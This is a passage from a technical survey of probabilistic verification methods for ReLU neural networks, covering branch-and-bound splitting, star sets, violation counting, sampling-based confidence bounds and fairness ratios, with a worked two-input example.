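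The ordered rule generally needed fewer splits on fully connected networks, especially on hard problems, but BaBSR-prob needed fewer on convolutional networks, by up to a factor of about a hundred. Wang and Tsiotras note that one layer of a convolutional image classifier can have tens of thousands of units, compared with hundreds or thousands in a layer of a fully connected one. The ordered rule must split on every unstable unit in a layer before it can move to a later layer, even if the unit barely affects the output.

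PREMAP, the preimage method that bounds the set of safe inputs from inside and outside, can also split on neurons. It passes a set of sampled inputs through the network once and chooses the unstable neuron whose sign divides the cell's volume most evenly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores used in yes/no verification are a poor fit for estimating volume because they are designed to improve the bound at the single worst input, while a volume depends on all the inputs in the cell.

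They also use multipliers to include the sign constraints in the bounds. On a branch with y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, adding β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ to an upper bound on f keeps it valid for any nonnegative β₁ and β₂. In the running example, f = 1.5 − 2x₁ on this branch, and the maximum of that formula over the whole square is 1.5. With both multipliers equal to 1, the x₁ terms cancel and the bound becomes 0.5, the true maximum on the branch. Zhang and colleagues report that optimizing the multipliers improved precision by up to 58.6% on average on one handwritten-digit task.

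### Why the method is complete

When a branch has no unstable units left, bound propagation uses no relaxation, so L and U both equal f, and the lower and upper bounds on each preactivation coincide. The two polytopes are then identical, and the gap is zero. Wang and Tsiotras base their completeness proof on this. Every split fixes one more unit and a network has finitely many units, so if the algorithm kept running, eventually no branch would have an unstable unit. The lower and upper bounds on p would then be equal, which is enough to decide whether p meets any given threshold.

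This result is in some ways stronger than the convergence result for boxes. It does not need the assumption that f = 0 has probability zero, because f is known exactly on every region, including flat ones. It also covers a threshold equal to p, so the method can prove "p is at most 5/16" in the running example, but the box-splitting loop never proves it.

BaB-prob is guaranteed to finish, but it could take a very large number of steps, since a network with two hidden layers of 256 units has up to 2⁵¹² activation patterns. In practice it has to reach a decision while most units are still unstable, which is more likely when the threshold is far from p. Impossible combinations of first-layer signs add little computation, because their upper probability bound is zero and the loop never selects them again.

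### Sampled probabilities

The proofs assume that polytope probabilities are computed exactly. For Gaussian inputs, an input satisfies the conditions on a branch with t constraints when t + 1 jointly Gaussian weighted sums are all at most zero. The probability is therefore a Gaussian integral over an orthant, the region where every coordinate has a given sign. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) derives the same form for the probability of a complete activation pattern. The error function is enough to compute the probability of one condition, but there is no general closed formula for many correlated conditions.

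In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 10⁵ random inputs instead. They stop when the estimated bound passes the threshold and calculate a confidence from Bernstein's inequality, a concentration inequality that takes the variance into account. If the estimate passes the threshold by a margin ε, they bound the probability of a wrong result by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{2V + \tfrac23\varepsilon}\right), \qquad V = \sum_B q_B(1-q_B),$$

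where N = 10⁵ and q_B is the probability estimated for branch B. If the confidence is below 1 − 10⁻⁴, the algorithm continues until it reaches that level or runs out of time. Over 99.5% of the successful runs exceeded it. Wang and Tsiotras count the others as successes too.

Under this formula, further splitting can increase the margin needed for a proof. Suppose we want to prove with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁴ that the safe probability is at least 0.95. With a single branch, V is about 0.045 and a margin of 0.003 is enough. If the safe probability is spread over many small branches, each with its own sample, V approaches 0.95 and the required margin grows to about 0.013. Estimating each branch's violating probability instead would avoid this growth, because these probabilities sum to only 0.05 near the threshold and V cannot exceed their sum.

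The confidence calculation also leaves out three sources of error, though their effects are probably small with 10⁵ samples per probability. First, V depends on the true probabilities, but Wang and Tsiotras use estimates of them. Second, the program checks the confidence again after more splits, and each check could pass because of sampling error, so the error probability of a whole run can be higher than that of one check. Third, the program uses the same random estimates to choose which branch to split, so branches with overestimated lower bounds are more likely to stay unsplit.

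The certificates are therefore probably sound, the same kind of guarantee one gets by running the network on random inputs and counting violations. Wang and Tsiotras used such a sampling tool to compute reference values accurate to 0.1% for 60 small test problems. Both versions of BaB-prob agreed with the reference on all 60, as did PV. PROVEN, which uses one linear bound without splitting, decided only nine. The agreement is good evidence against gross errors in the program, although even an error rate of a few percent could plausibly give 60 successes out of 60.

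### Gaussian inputs need a bounded domain

BaB-prob assumes that all inputs lie in a bounded set because the upper line for an unstable unit requires finite limits l and u. For unbounded inputs, Wang and Tsiotras use a bounded set that contains the input with probability 1 − δ. Their small test problems use a Gaussian truncated to the ball that holds 99.7% of its probability.

A bound for the full Gaussian has to count the truncated 0.3% of the probability mass as undecided, so it can never show that failures are rarer than 0.3%.

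The ball's radius also sets the scale of the noise. In the tests on handwritten digits, the 99.7% ball has a radius of 0.02 in 784 dimensions, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.0007 per pixel.

Once every unit has a fixed sign, the method needs no relaxation or truncation. If the inputs in the running example are independent Gaussians with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, over the whole plane instead of the square, then y₁ and y₂ are independent with mean 0, and each sign pattern has probability 1/4. The violating parts of the four patterns have probabilities 0.1335, 0.0393, 0.0393 and 0, so p ≈ 0.212, with no tail probability left to bound.

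### Enumerating patterns from sample inputs

Before BaB-prob, Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) introduced SpaceScanner, a verifier based on complete activation patterns, in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*. It borrows from symbolic execution, a testing technique that runs a program on a concrete input and records the conditions that determined the path of the run. For a ReLU network, these conditions are the signs of the preactivations, and they define the polytope around the input. SpaceScanner then measures the probability that an input falls in this polytope. It efficiently rejects inputs that repeat an activation pattern it has already recorded.

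In the running example, the input (0.9, 0.5) turns both units on, which identifies the right-hand triangle, where f = 1.5 − 2x₁. The violating part of this triangle has probability 3/16 and the safe part 1/16, so this one input is enough to show that p lies in [0.1875, 0.9375]. An input from the top triangle narrows this to [0.25, 0.75], and inputs from the other two triangles determine p exactly.

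The unexplored regions make up the undecided mass, so the interval is sound at any time and narrows as SpaceScanner explores more paths. Converse and colleagues contrast this with purely statistical methods, which can underestimate the effect of improbable inputs. Rare regions still take a long time to find. If the inputs are drawn at random from the input distribution, a region with probability 10⁻⁶ takes a million draws on average to find, and once the explored regions hold 99% of the probability, only one draw in a hundred lands somewhere new. Until a region is found, it stays in the undecided mass, so the interval is wider but still sound. Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues (2020) tried this kind of analysis on ACAS Xu in *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks*.

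SpaceScanner starts from complete patterns, so each new region requires a polytope computation with one constraint per unit, however little probability the region has. BaB-prob can settle many patterns at once when its linear bounds are tight enough.

### Probabilistic star sets

ProbStar (probabilistic star) passes sets of inputs through the network and splits them at each unstable unit. It extends the star set, which *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) defines as all points c + Vα whose coefficients α satisfy a given condition, where c is a center and V is a matrix of basis vectors. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, writes the condition as linear inequalities Cα ≤ d and gives α a multivariate normal distribution. The probability of the set is then the probability that Cα ≤ d.

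Applying a linear layer z → Wz + b to a set in this form takes very little computation, because c becomes Wc + b, V becomes WV, and the inequalities stay the same. A polytope stored as inequalities on z itself would need new inequalities after every layer, and these are laborious to compute when W cannot be inverted. *NNV* (2020), a verification tool for neural networks and control systems, uses star sets for this reason. According to its documentation, they are much faster than general polyhedra.

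When a ReLU unit's preactivation can take either sign on the set, the exact algorithm makes two copies of the set. It adds the inequality that the preactivation is at least zero to one copy. It adds the opposite inequality to the other and sets the unit's row of V and entry of c to zero in that copy. All the inequalities are on the original α, so the algorithm never has to propagate probabilities through the nonlinear part of the network.

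For the running example with Gaussian inputs restricted to the square, one can take c = (0.5, 0.5), V = 0.25 times the identity matrix, and coefficients between −2 and 2. The copy with both units on has the added condition |α₂| ≤ α₁. Its output is f = 0.5 − 0.5α₁, which violates the property when α₁ > 1. The verifier computes the probability of this violating set and adds the probabilities of the violating sets in the other three copies.

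*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a tool that implements this. Its exact algorithm explores every path through the network, which takes a lot of computation. The approximate version saves memory by dropping intermediate sets whose probability is below a threshold chosen by the user, but working out each set's probability can also take a lot of computation. A valid upper bound on p has to include all of the dropped probability, as with the small cells that Li and colleagues stop refining.

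"Exact" here refers to the treatment of the ReLU units. The probability of each final set is still a Gaussian integral under linear constraints, and standard numerical methods for such integrals usually return an estimate with an estimated error. ProbStar and BaB-prob both have this problem, though ProbStar's sets have many more constraints when it has split on many units. StarV's input distribution is also a truncated Gaussian, so the correction for the missing tail applies to it too.

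### Networks with curved activation functions

Neuron splitting gives exact results only when the activation function is piecewise linear. ReLU has two linear pieces, so each unit needs at most two branches. Satlin, one of the functions for which Tran and colleagues support probabilistic verification, rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides, so a unit can need three. Tanh is curved, and fixing the sign of its input still leaves a curve on each side. Wang and Tsiotras note that BaB-prob also runs with curved functions like tanh, but their completeness proof covers only ReLU, with an extension to other piecewise-linear functions. Box splitting doesn't have this restriction, because CROWN's bounds tighten as the cells shrink even when the activation function is tanh.

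## Exact counting, random sampling and mixed guarantees

If the inputs are uniform on a finite grid, the violation probability is the number of violating grid points divided by the size of the grid. Marzari and colleagues give an exact algorithm for this count and a faster randomized one whose bounds are only probably sound. Running the network on random inputs also gives probably sound bounds, so a more elaborate randomized method needs some advantage over plain sampling.

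### Counting violating inputs

Marzari and colleagues define #DNN-Verification as the problem of counting the inputs to a network that meet one condition (usually lying in a box) and whose outputs meet a second condition, which describes a violation. The count is finite because a computer represents only finitely many numbers. In most of their experiments, the inputs have three decimal places. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) treats the inputs as continuous and computes the violation rate instead of a count.

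In the running example, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 10,201 points, of which 3,175 (31.1%) violate the property. This share is slightly below the exact area of 31.25%.

The exact algorithm asks an ordinary verifier two questions about each cell:

```
rate(C):
    if the verifier proves that C has no violating point:  return 0
    if the verifier proves that C has no safe point:       return 1
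    cut C into two equal halves C1 and C2
    return (rate(C1) + rate(C2)) / 2
```

The recursion must end, because a cell with a single grid point cannot contain both a violating and a safe point. A complete verifier always answers both questions correctly, so unlike ProbabilityBounds, the algorithm never splits a cell merely because its bounds are loose. But computing each answer can take exponential time. On three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the algorithm took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

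### What #P-completeness implies

The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to a yes/no problem in NP. A problem in #P is #P-complete if every other problem in #P reduces to it. A fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Marzari and colleagues prove that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete by translating logical formulas into networks.

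The formulas are conjunctions of clauses with three literals each, such as "a or b or not c". With 0 for false and 1 for true, this clause becomes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\bigr),$$

which is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the values y₁, …, yₙ of all n clauses. The sum equals n exactly when the formula is true, so one can define that output as the violation. Every satisfying assignment then corresponds to one violating input, and the two counts are equal. Counting satisfying assignments is a standard #P-complete problem. #DNN-Verification also belongs to #P, since checking whether a given grid point violates the property takes one run of the network.

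The one-to-one match requires every input to be 0 or 1. If fractions were allowed, a = b = 0.5 and c = 1 would also give y = 1, but would not correspond to any assignment.

The theorem implies that no fast exact algorithm works for all networks, unless P equals NP. It does not show that a particular trained network is hard to analyze, and Boetius and colleagues note that it leaves open which problems are solvable in practice. The networks in the proof have one input per logical variable and a single hidden layer, so their difficulty comes from the number of inputs. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer has few enough linear pieces for a computer to go through them all.

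The theorem also concerns exact counts. A randomized algorithm can estimate the violation rate to within one percentage point, with high confidence, using a number of runs that does not depend on the network. A relative guarantee, such as "correct to within a factor of two", is much harder to achieve because the algorithm would have to distinguish zero violating points from one, which is the original NP-complete question.

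### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, the randomized algorithm of Marzari and colleagues, shrinks the domain until an exact counter can handle what is left. It works as follows.

1. Draw random inputs from the current cell and keep the violating ones.
2. Cut the cell at the median of these points along one input, so that about half of the violations lie on each side. The next round uses the next input.
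3. Toss a fair coin to choose one side and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the exact counter finishes within a fraction of a second.

If the algorithm made s cuts, the i-th of which kept a share αᵢ of the cell's volume, and the last cell has violation rate r, the estimate is

$$2^{\,s-\beta}\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_s\, r,$$

where β is a small positive safety factor. The product α₁⋯αₛr is the violating volume in the last cell as a share of the whole domain. Multiplying by 2ˢ makes up for the discarded halves.

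The estimate from one run is a lower bound on the true violation rate p with probability at least 1 − 2^(−β). To see why, give every violating point a weight of 1 and every other point a weight of 0. Each cut doubles the weights on the chosen side and sets the rest to 0. Since a fair coin chooses the side, each point's expected weight stays the same wherever the cut falls. The average final weight over the whole domain therefore has expected value p. The estimate is 2^(−β) times this average, so it exceeds p only when the average exceeds 2^β·p. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 2^(−β).

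The algorithm repeats this t times with independent coin flips and returns the smallest estimate. That estimate is too high only if all t estimates are too high, so the lower bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives a probability of at least 99.2%.

To get an upper bound on p, one counts safe inputs instead of violating ones and subtracts the resulting lower bound on the safe fraction from 1. Marzari and colleagues assign the two-sided interval the same confidence as each bound alone, but either bound could fail, so the proof guarantees only 98.4% confidence that both hold.

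In the running example, the median of the violating points along x₁ is 0.84375. A cut there leaves a violating area of 5/32 on each side, so either choice gives an estimate of 2 × 5/32 = 5/16 before the safety factor. A cut at x₁ = 0.5 would put all the violations on the right. The coin flip would then give 0 or 0.625, which still averages 0.3125, but the smallest of 350 estimates would almost certainly be 0, making the bound valid but useless.

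Even perfectly balanced cuts cannot remove the factor 2^(−β). For a two-input network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, the intervals that Marzari and colleagues report lie close to this limit:

| β | Repetitions t | Limit with perfectly balanced cuts | Reported interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | [54.46%, 55.84%] | [54.13%, 57.5%] | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | [51.52%, 58.22%] | [51.36%, 59.17%] | 8 min |
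| 1.5 | 5 | [19.52%, 84.17%] | [19.39%, 84.35%] | 32 s |

The lower bound also depends on the last count not being too high. Marzari and colleagues warn that an incomplete verifier can overcount. Their experiments use ProVe as the counter, which Corsi and colleagues say over-approximates the violating region. The stated confidence may therefore be slightly too high.

### ε-ProVe

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, want to list the safe regions as well as measure their total size, for example to find where a network needs retraining. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, is a box-splitting loop that estimates the range of f by sampling instead of computing bounds. It evaluates the network at n random points in each cell, then labels the cell safe if the smallest output is at least zero and violating if the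 largest is negative. Otherwise it halves the cell, and it stops splitting when cells reach a minimum size ε.

A sampled range always lies within the true range, so it can miss a violation, whereas linear bounds enclose the true range. On the left half of the running example, linear bounds give a minimum of −1/6 and leave the cell undecided. Every sampled output there is at least zero, so ε-ProVe correctly marks the cell safe without another cut.

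Suppose that more than a share 1 − R of a cell violates the property. Each random point then misses the violating part with probability less than R, and all n points miss it with probability less than Rⁿ. A cell declared safe therefore has a violating share of at most 1 − R, with confidence

$$\alpha = 1 - R^{\,n}.$$

This is a tolerance limit, a statistical tool that Wilks introduced in 1942, and it requires no knowledge of how the outputs are distributed. If the algorithm returns m cells and uses separate samples for each, Marzari and colleagues derive that all m statements hold together with probability α if

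$$n \ge \log_R\bigl(1 - \alpha^{1/m}\bigr).$$

For R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, one cell needs 1,379 samples and 10,000 cells need about 3,220 each. The experiments use 3,500. Strictly, m should count every tested cell, including those the algorithm goes on to split, because each test can be wrong. With 3,500 samples, the error probability per test is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which allows about 41,000 tests at that α.

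The guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each "safe" cell to violate the property. With 3,500 samples, the probability of missing a violating part is 3% if it fills 0.1% of a cell and 70% if it fills 0.01%. The total volume of the returned cells must therefore be multiplied by 0.995 to give a lower bound on the safe volume. Even if ε-ProVe declares the entire domain safe, up to 0.5% of it may violate the property.

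Marzari and colleagues also prove that, for d inputs scaled to [0, 1], the returned cells cover at least a share ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe region if that region can be divided into boxes with sides of at least kε. The theorem requires R > 1 − εᵈ, so with R = 0.995 and five inputs, ε would have to exceed 0.34. No box in the domain would then have sides of 3ε, the smallest size for which the formula gives a share above zero. The theorem therefore gives no coverage guarantee for five-input networks at R = 0.995, although in the published tests the returned area was within a few percent of the reference values.

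### Plain random sampling

The simplest method draws N inputs from the stated distribution and takes the share p̂ that violate the property. Let Xᵢ be 1 if input i violates the property and 0 otherwise. The earlier derivation of Hoeffding's inequality for weighted sums used a symmetric interval around the mean, but a variable with only two values allows a tighter bound. For any s > 0,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{s(X_i-p)}\bigr] = -sp + \ln\bigl(1 - p + pe^{s}\bigr).$$

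At s = 0 this function and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is q(1 − q) with q = peˢ/(1 − p + peˢ), which lies between 0 and 1, so the second derivative is at most 1/4 and the function is at most s²/8. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of the sum of N independent terms, gives

$$\mathbb{P}[\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon] \;\le\; e^{-sN\varepsilon + Ns^2/8} \;=\; e^{-2N\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{for } s = 4\varepsilon.$$

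The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. With confidence 1 − δ, p therefore lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of p̂. For 1,000 samples and 99.9% confidence this is 0.062. Neither the size of the network nor the number of inputs enters the formula.

This standard is hard for CountingProVe to meet. In the two-input test, where the true rate is 55.22%, each median alone used 1.5 million violating points. Counting violations among 1.5 million random inputs would estimate p to within 0.16 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. CountingProVe took 34 minutes to produce an interval 3.4 points wide at slightly lower confidence. Both guarantees are probabilistic. CountingProVe's error is proportional to p, which would be an advantage when p is small, but its uniform sampler then finds few of the violating points it needs to place the cuts well.

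ε-ProVe takes more samples than a plain estimate needs as well. With 1,000 cells it uses at least 3.5 million, while 152,000 samples from the whole domain would give p to within 0.005. In return it shows where the safe regions are.

### Sampling only the undecided cells

Certified cells and random samples can share the work. Suppose box splitting has settled a safe mass S and a violating mass V, and the undecided mass is W = 1 − S − V. If r is the violation probability within the undecided cells, then

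$$p = V + W\,r.$$

Only r is unknown. To sample from the undecided part, one picks an undecided cell with probability proportional to its mass and then draws an input inside it. If r̂ is the violating share of N such samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

$$\bigl|\,p - (V + W\hat r)\,\bigr| \;\le\; W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The error shrinks in proportion to W. In the running example, after the third round, S = 0.5, V = 0.25 and W = 0.25, and a quarter of the undecided area violates the property. The table assumes that the sampled shares equal their expected values.

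| Method | Interval for p | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cells only | [0.25, 0.5] | certain |
| 1,000 samples from the whole square | 0.3125 ± 0.062 | 99.9% |
| Certified cells and 1,000 samples from the undecided part | 0.3125 ± 0.015 | 99.9% |

Plain sampling would need 16 times as many samples to reach the interval width in the last row, because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the width. CROWN alone would need more than 256 equal boxes to get an interval that narrow.

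Making more cuts before sampling makes each sample more useful but takes more computation. The fourth and fifth rounds of the example bound twelve more cells and reduce W from 0.25 to 0.1875, which makes 1,000 samples as useful as 1,778 would have been without those rounds. For a network with m layers of n neurons, layer-by-layer CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations and one evaluation takes about mn², so one CROWN run takes roughly as much computation as mn evaluations. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons, twelve runs would take about as much as 3,600 evaluations. If they reduced W by the same amount, they would be worthwhile with 100,000 samples but not with 1,000.

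As in BaB-prob, reusing the samples that guided the cuts or checking the interval repeatedly would lower the true confidence. The formula is therefore valid only if the partition and N are fixed in advance and the estimate uses new samples.

### Published methods that mix proof and sampling

Combining program analysis with random sampling is older than neural network verification. *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* describes its method as the first sound mixture of statistical estimates and static analysis, which reasons about a program without running it. HyLeak, from *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018), analyzes some paths through a program precisely and samples others to estimate how much secret information leaks.

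*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) comes closest to the scheme above, though it deals with ordinary programs that take whole-number inputs. Its tool, DiSE, divides the inputs along the program's own branching conditions and uses a solver to try to prove that the result is the same throughout each region. It samples inside the regions where the solver fails. In the paper's illustration, a program monitor can go wrong only for inputs of at least 50, which have probability 0.0057. One solver call rules out failure below 50, and each sample from the remaining inputs is worth about 176 samples from the full distribution. When a region is a box, DiSE samples each input from its distribution truncated to the box, so it discards no samples.

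They prove that with confidence 1 − δ the error is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + W_{\text{open}},$$

where ε_stat adds up the sampling errors of the sampled regions, weighted by their mass, and W_open is the mass that the program has neither settled nor sampled. The result stays valid whenever the program stops, because it uses confidence sequences. These are intervals that hold for all sample sizes simultaneously, and they are somewhat wider than an interval for one fixed size.

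DiSE keeps a separate confidence bound for each region, which can waste samples. In the running example, separate Hoeffding bounds on 500 samples from each of the two undecided strips would give ±0.023 instead of ±0.015. DiSE's bounds adapt to the variance, so they recover some of this loss when nearly all the inputs in a region behave alike.

Ray and Thakkar compared the mixture with its two ingredients on 126 programs from a software verification contest, with up to 2,000 samples each.

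| Method | Median half-width | Programs solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Solver only | 0.043 | 51 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

DiSE was clearly better than the solver alone but only about as good as plain sampling, with 64 wins to 62. Many of the programs have a rate very near zero, where a sampling interval is already narrow. The sampling baseline also used a fixed number of samples, so its intervals avoided the extra width that DiSE needs in order to stop at any time.

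The theorem assumes a deterministic program with finitely many inputs, and a neural network run at machine precision meets this assumption. It also requires the probability of each region, a correct way to decide whether the property holds or fails throughout a region, and a valid confidence bound. For a network, box probabilities would supply the first and CROWN the second.

Network verifiers have mostly used samples outside the proof. Li and colleagues use them to place cuts, and Zhang and colleagues use them to pick the cell where their polytope misses the most volume, so both guarantees are still certain. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples in the proof. It replaces the computed range of each preactivation with the smallest and largest values seen in a random sample, then runs linear bound propagation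 as usual. If a third unit in the running example received f, CROWN would give it the range [−1, 0.5], while samples would give nearly the true range of [−0.5, 0.5]. The narrower range would lower the unit's upper line and tighten the final bounds. These bounds would hold only with a stated confidence, since a few inputs may produce values outside the sampled ranges.

### Certain bounds or confidence bounds

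Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that are certain to hold for high-risk uses such as medicine, autonomous driving and flight. An experiment in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) supports this view. One million random inputs produced no violation, but the sound verifier ProVe_SLR found a violation rate of 0.00012%.

The experiment is evidence against reporting an estimate without its confidence bound, but not against sampling itself. At the true violation rate, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average, and there is a 30% chance of finding none. When N samples contain no violation, the violation probability p is at most ln(1/δ)/N with confidence 1 − δ. For a million samples and 99.9% confidence, this bound is 0.0007%, which is above the true rate and so would have been correct.

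Cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only 2.8 times as many samples for the same interval width. At that level, a bug in the verifier or a rounding error is more likely to cause a false certificate than an unlucky sample is, and both can also affect sound verifiers.

Bounds that hold with certainty have two advantages over statistical ones, however many samples are drawn. First, a developer cannot get a false bound by rerunning the method. A test with 99.9% confidence, repeated 1,000 times with new random seeds, has a 63% chance of giving at least one wrong result. An outsider can prevent this by fixing the seed in advance. Second, the partition shows where the violations are, which matters because Corsi and colleagues found them concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit. A controller could switch to a backup in those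 regions.

The main argument for confidence bounds is that they apply widely, because sampling requires only the ability to run the network. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) handles any input distribution that can be sampled, as well as randomized networks. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests whether outputs stay in a given set with the required probability and, if they do not, computes how far the set must expand to reach that probability. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) estimates the robustness of language models statistically, on the grounds that formal verification is computationally intractable for models with millions or billions of parameters.

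For networks of that size there may be no certified cells, so a confidence bound may be the only bound available. The argument for a confidence bound is weaker for small networks with few inputs, where box splitting can settle most of the probability in seconds. It is also weaker when the threshold is tiny, because the number of plain samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the threshold. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) addresses rare violations with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. But Ray and Thakkar point out that such methods usually report either a point estimate or an interval that is correct only in the limit of many samples, and neither is a guarantee for the samples drawn.

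## Ratios of probabilities and the verification of fairness

Some properties compare several probabilities instead of limiting one. The standard examples are fairness rules, most commonly demographic parity, which compares how often a network accepts members of two groups. A verifier can check such a rule by bounding each probability separately and then doing arithmetic on the bounds.

### Demographic parity as four probabilities

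Suppose a network decides on loans and accepts applicant x when f(x) ≥ 0. Demographic parity requires that

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}[f(x) \ge 0 \mid x \text{ disadvantaged}]}{\mathbb{P}[f(x) \ge 0 \mid x \text{ advantaged}]} \;\ge\; \gamma,$$

where γ = 0.8 is a common choice. Hiding group membership from the network does not guarantee parity, because other inputs may be correlated with it.

A conditional probability is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition. Boetius and colleagues use this to rewrite the ratio as

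$$\frac{p_1\,p_4}{p_2\,p_3}, \qquad \begin{aligned} p_1 &= \mathbb{P}[\text{accepted and disadvantaged}], & p_2 &= \mathbb{P}[\text{disadvantaged}],\\ p_3 &= \mathbb{P}[\text{accepted and advantaged}], & p_4 &= \mathbb{P}[\text{advantaged}]. \end{aligned}$$

PV runs a separate ProbabilityBounds loop for each of the four probabilities. Each loop needs a function that is at least zero exactly when the event occurs. Let the input xₐ be 1 for advantaged applicants and 0 for the others. Then min(f(x), −xₐ) works for p₁ and min(f(x), xₐ − 1) for p₃. Since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), linear bound propagation treats the minimum as one more ReLU layer. The functions for p₂ and p₄ are −xₐ and xₐ − 1, which don't involve the network, so a single split on xₐ gives both probabilities exactly.

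After each round PV applies interval arithmetic to the four pairs of bounds. The ratio rises with p₁ and p₄ and falls with p₂ and p₃, so

$$\frac{\underline p_1\,\underline p_4}{\overline p_2\,\overline p_3} \;\le\; \frac{p_1\,p_4}{p_2\,p_3} \;\le\; \frac{\overline p_1\,\overline p_4}{\underline p_2\,\underline p_3}.$$

PV proves the claim once the left end is at least γ and refutes it once the right end is below γ. Otherwise the loops continue. The right end is infinite while the lower bound on p₂ or p₃ is still 0, as it is at the start.

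### A worked example

Suppose the running example's network accepts an applicant when f is at least zero, and 40% of applicants are disadvantaged, with inputs uniform on the unit square. For the other 60%, x₂ is also uniform between 0 and 1, but x₁ is uniform between 0 and 0.75. The network does not receive group membership as an input.

The network accepts 11/16 of the disadvantaged group. The region it rejects has area 5/16. Of this, an area of 1/4 lies beyond x₁ = 0.75, where there are no advantaged applicants. The remaining 1/16 is 1/12 of the area that advantaged applicants occupy, so the network accepts 11/12 of them. The ratio of the two acceptance rates is therefore exactly 0.75, and the network fails a threshold of 0.8.

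The table shows what CROWN's bounds prove when one divides the square into equal boxes. An upper bound of exactly 0 on f again counts as proof of rejection.

| Side of each box | Bounds on p₁ | Bounds on p₃ | Interval for the ratio | Is it at least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | [0.2, 0.3] | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.5, 1.125] | undecided |
| 1/8 | [0.25, 0.2875] | [0.5, 0.575] | [0.652, 0.863] | undecided |
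| 1/16 | [0.2656, 0.2813] | [0.5312, 0.5625] | [0.708, 0.794] | no |

For the boxes of side 1/8, the upper end is 0.2875 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8625, which is too high to refute the claim. Halving the sides again brings it below 0.8, although the ratio is still uncertain by almost 0.09.

### Small groups

Errors in p₁ matter more when the group is small, because the ratio divides p₁ by p₂. If the loop for p₁ leaves 0.1% of all applicants undecided, the acceptance rate of a group that makes up 40% of the population is uncertain by 0.25 percentage points. For a group that makes up 1%, the uncertainty is 10 percentage points.

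This doesn't necessarily mean more work. In the loop for p₁, BaBSB gives a cut on xₐ a score of 1 and a cut on either of the other inputs a score of 0, so it separates the groups first. It then bounds the same cells in the same order regardless of the group's size, because making the group smaller scales down all their probabilities by the same factor.

The probability of a small group is harder to bound when no single cut isolates the group. Suppose the group is the applicants with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.9, a triangle with area 0.005 in a corner of the square. No box with sides of 1/16 fits inside it, so the lower bound on p₂ is 0 and the ratio has no finite upper bound. With sides of 1/64, the bounds on p₂ are [0.0037, 0.0068]. These differ by a factor of almost 1.9, which widens the bounds on the ratio by the same factor.

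### Conditioning on a polytope

Conditions such as "x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.9" are linear inequalities, and several together define a polytope Ax ≤ b. Verifying a network only for inputs in a polytope leads to the same kind of ratio. The numerator is the probability that an input lies in the polytope and violates the property, and the denominator is the probability that it lies in the polytope. The minimum that encodes "and" now includes every entry of b − Ax. Boetius and colleagues advise first checking that the denominator is positive, which the same loop can do.

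Dividing the two intervals loses accuracy, because the event in the numerator is part of the event in the denominator. This is the dependency problem again. One can avoid it by writing the ratio as A/(A + B), where A is the probability of a violation inside the polytope and B the probability of a safe input inside it. The ratio rises with A and falls with B, so its extremes are

$$\frac{\underline A}{\underline A + \overline B} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\overline A}{\overline A + \underline B}.$$

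In the running example restricted to x₁ ≥ x₂, the true value is 1/2. Boxes of side 1/8 give bounds of [0.389, 0.714] with plain division and [0.412, 0.645] with the second form.

### A ratio exactly at the threshold

If the threshold in the loan example were 0.75 instead of 0.8, the claim would be true, but cutting the square into boxes would never prove it, for the same reason that this method never proves "p is at most 5/16".

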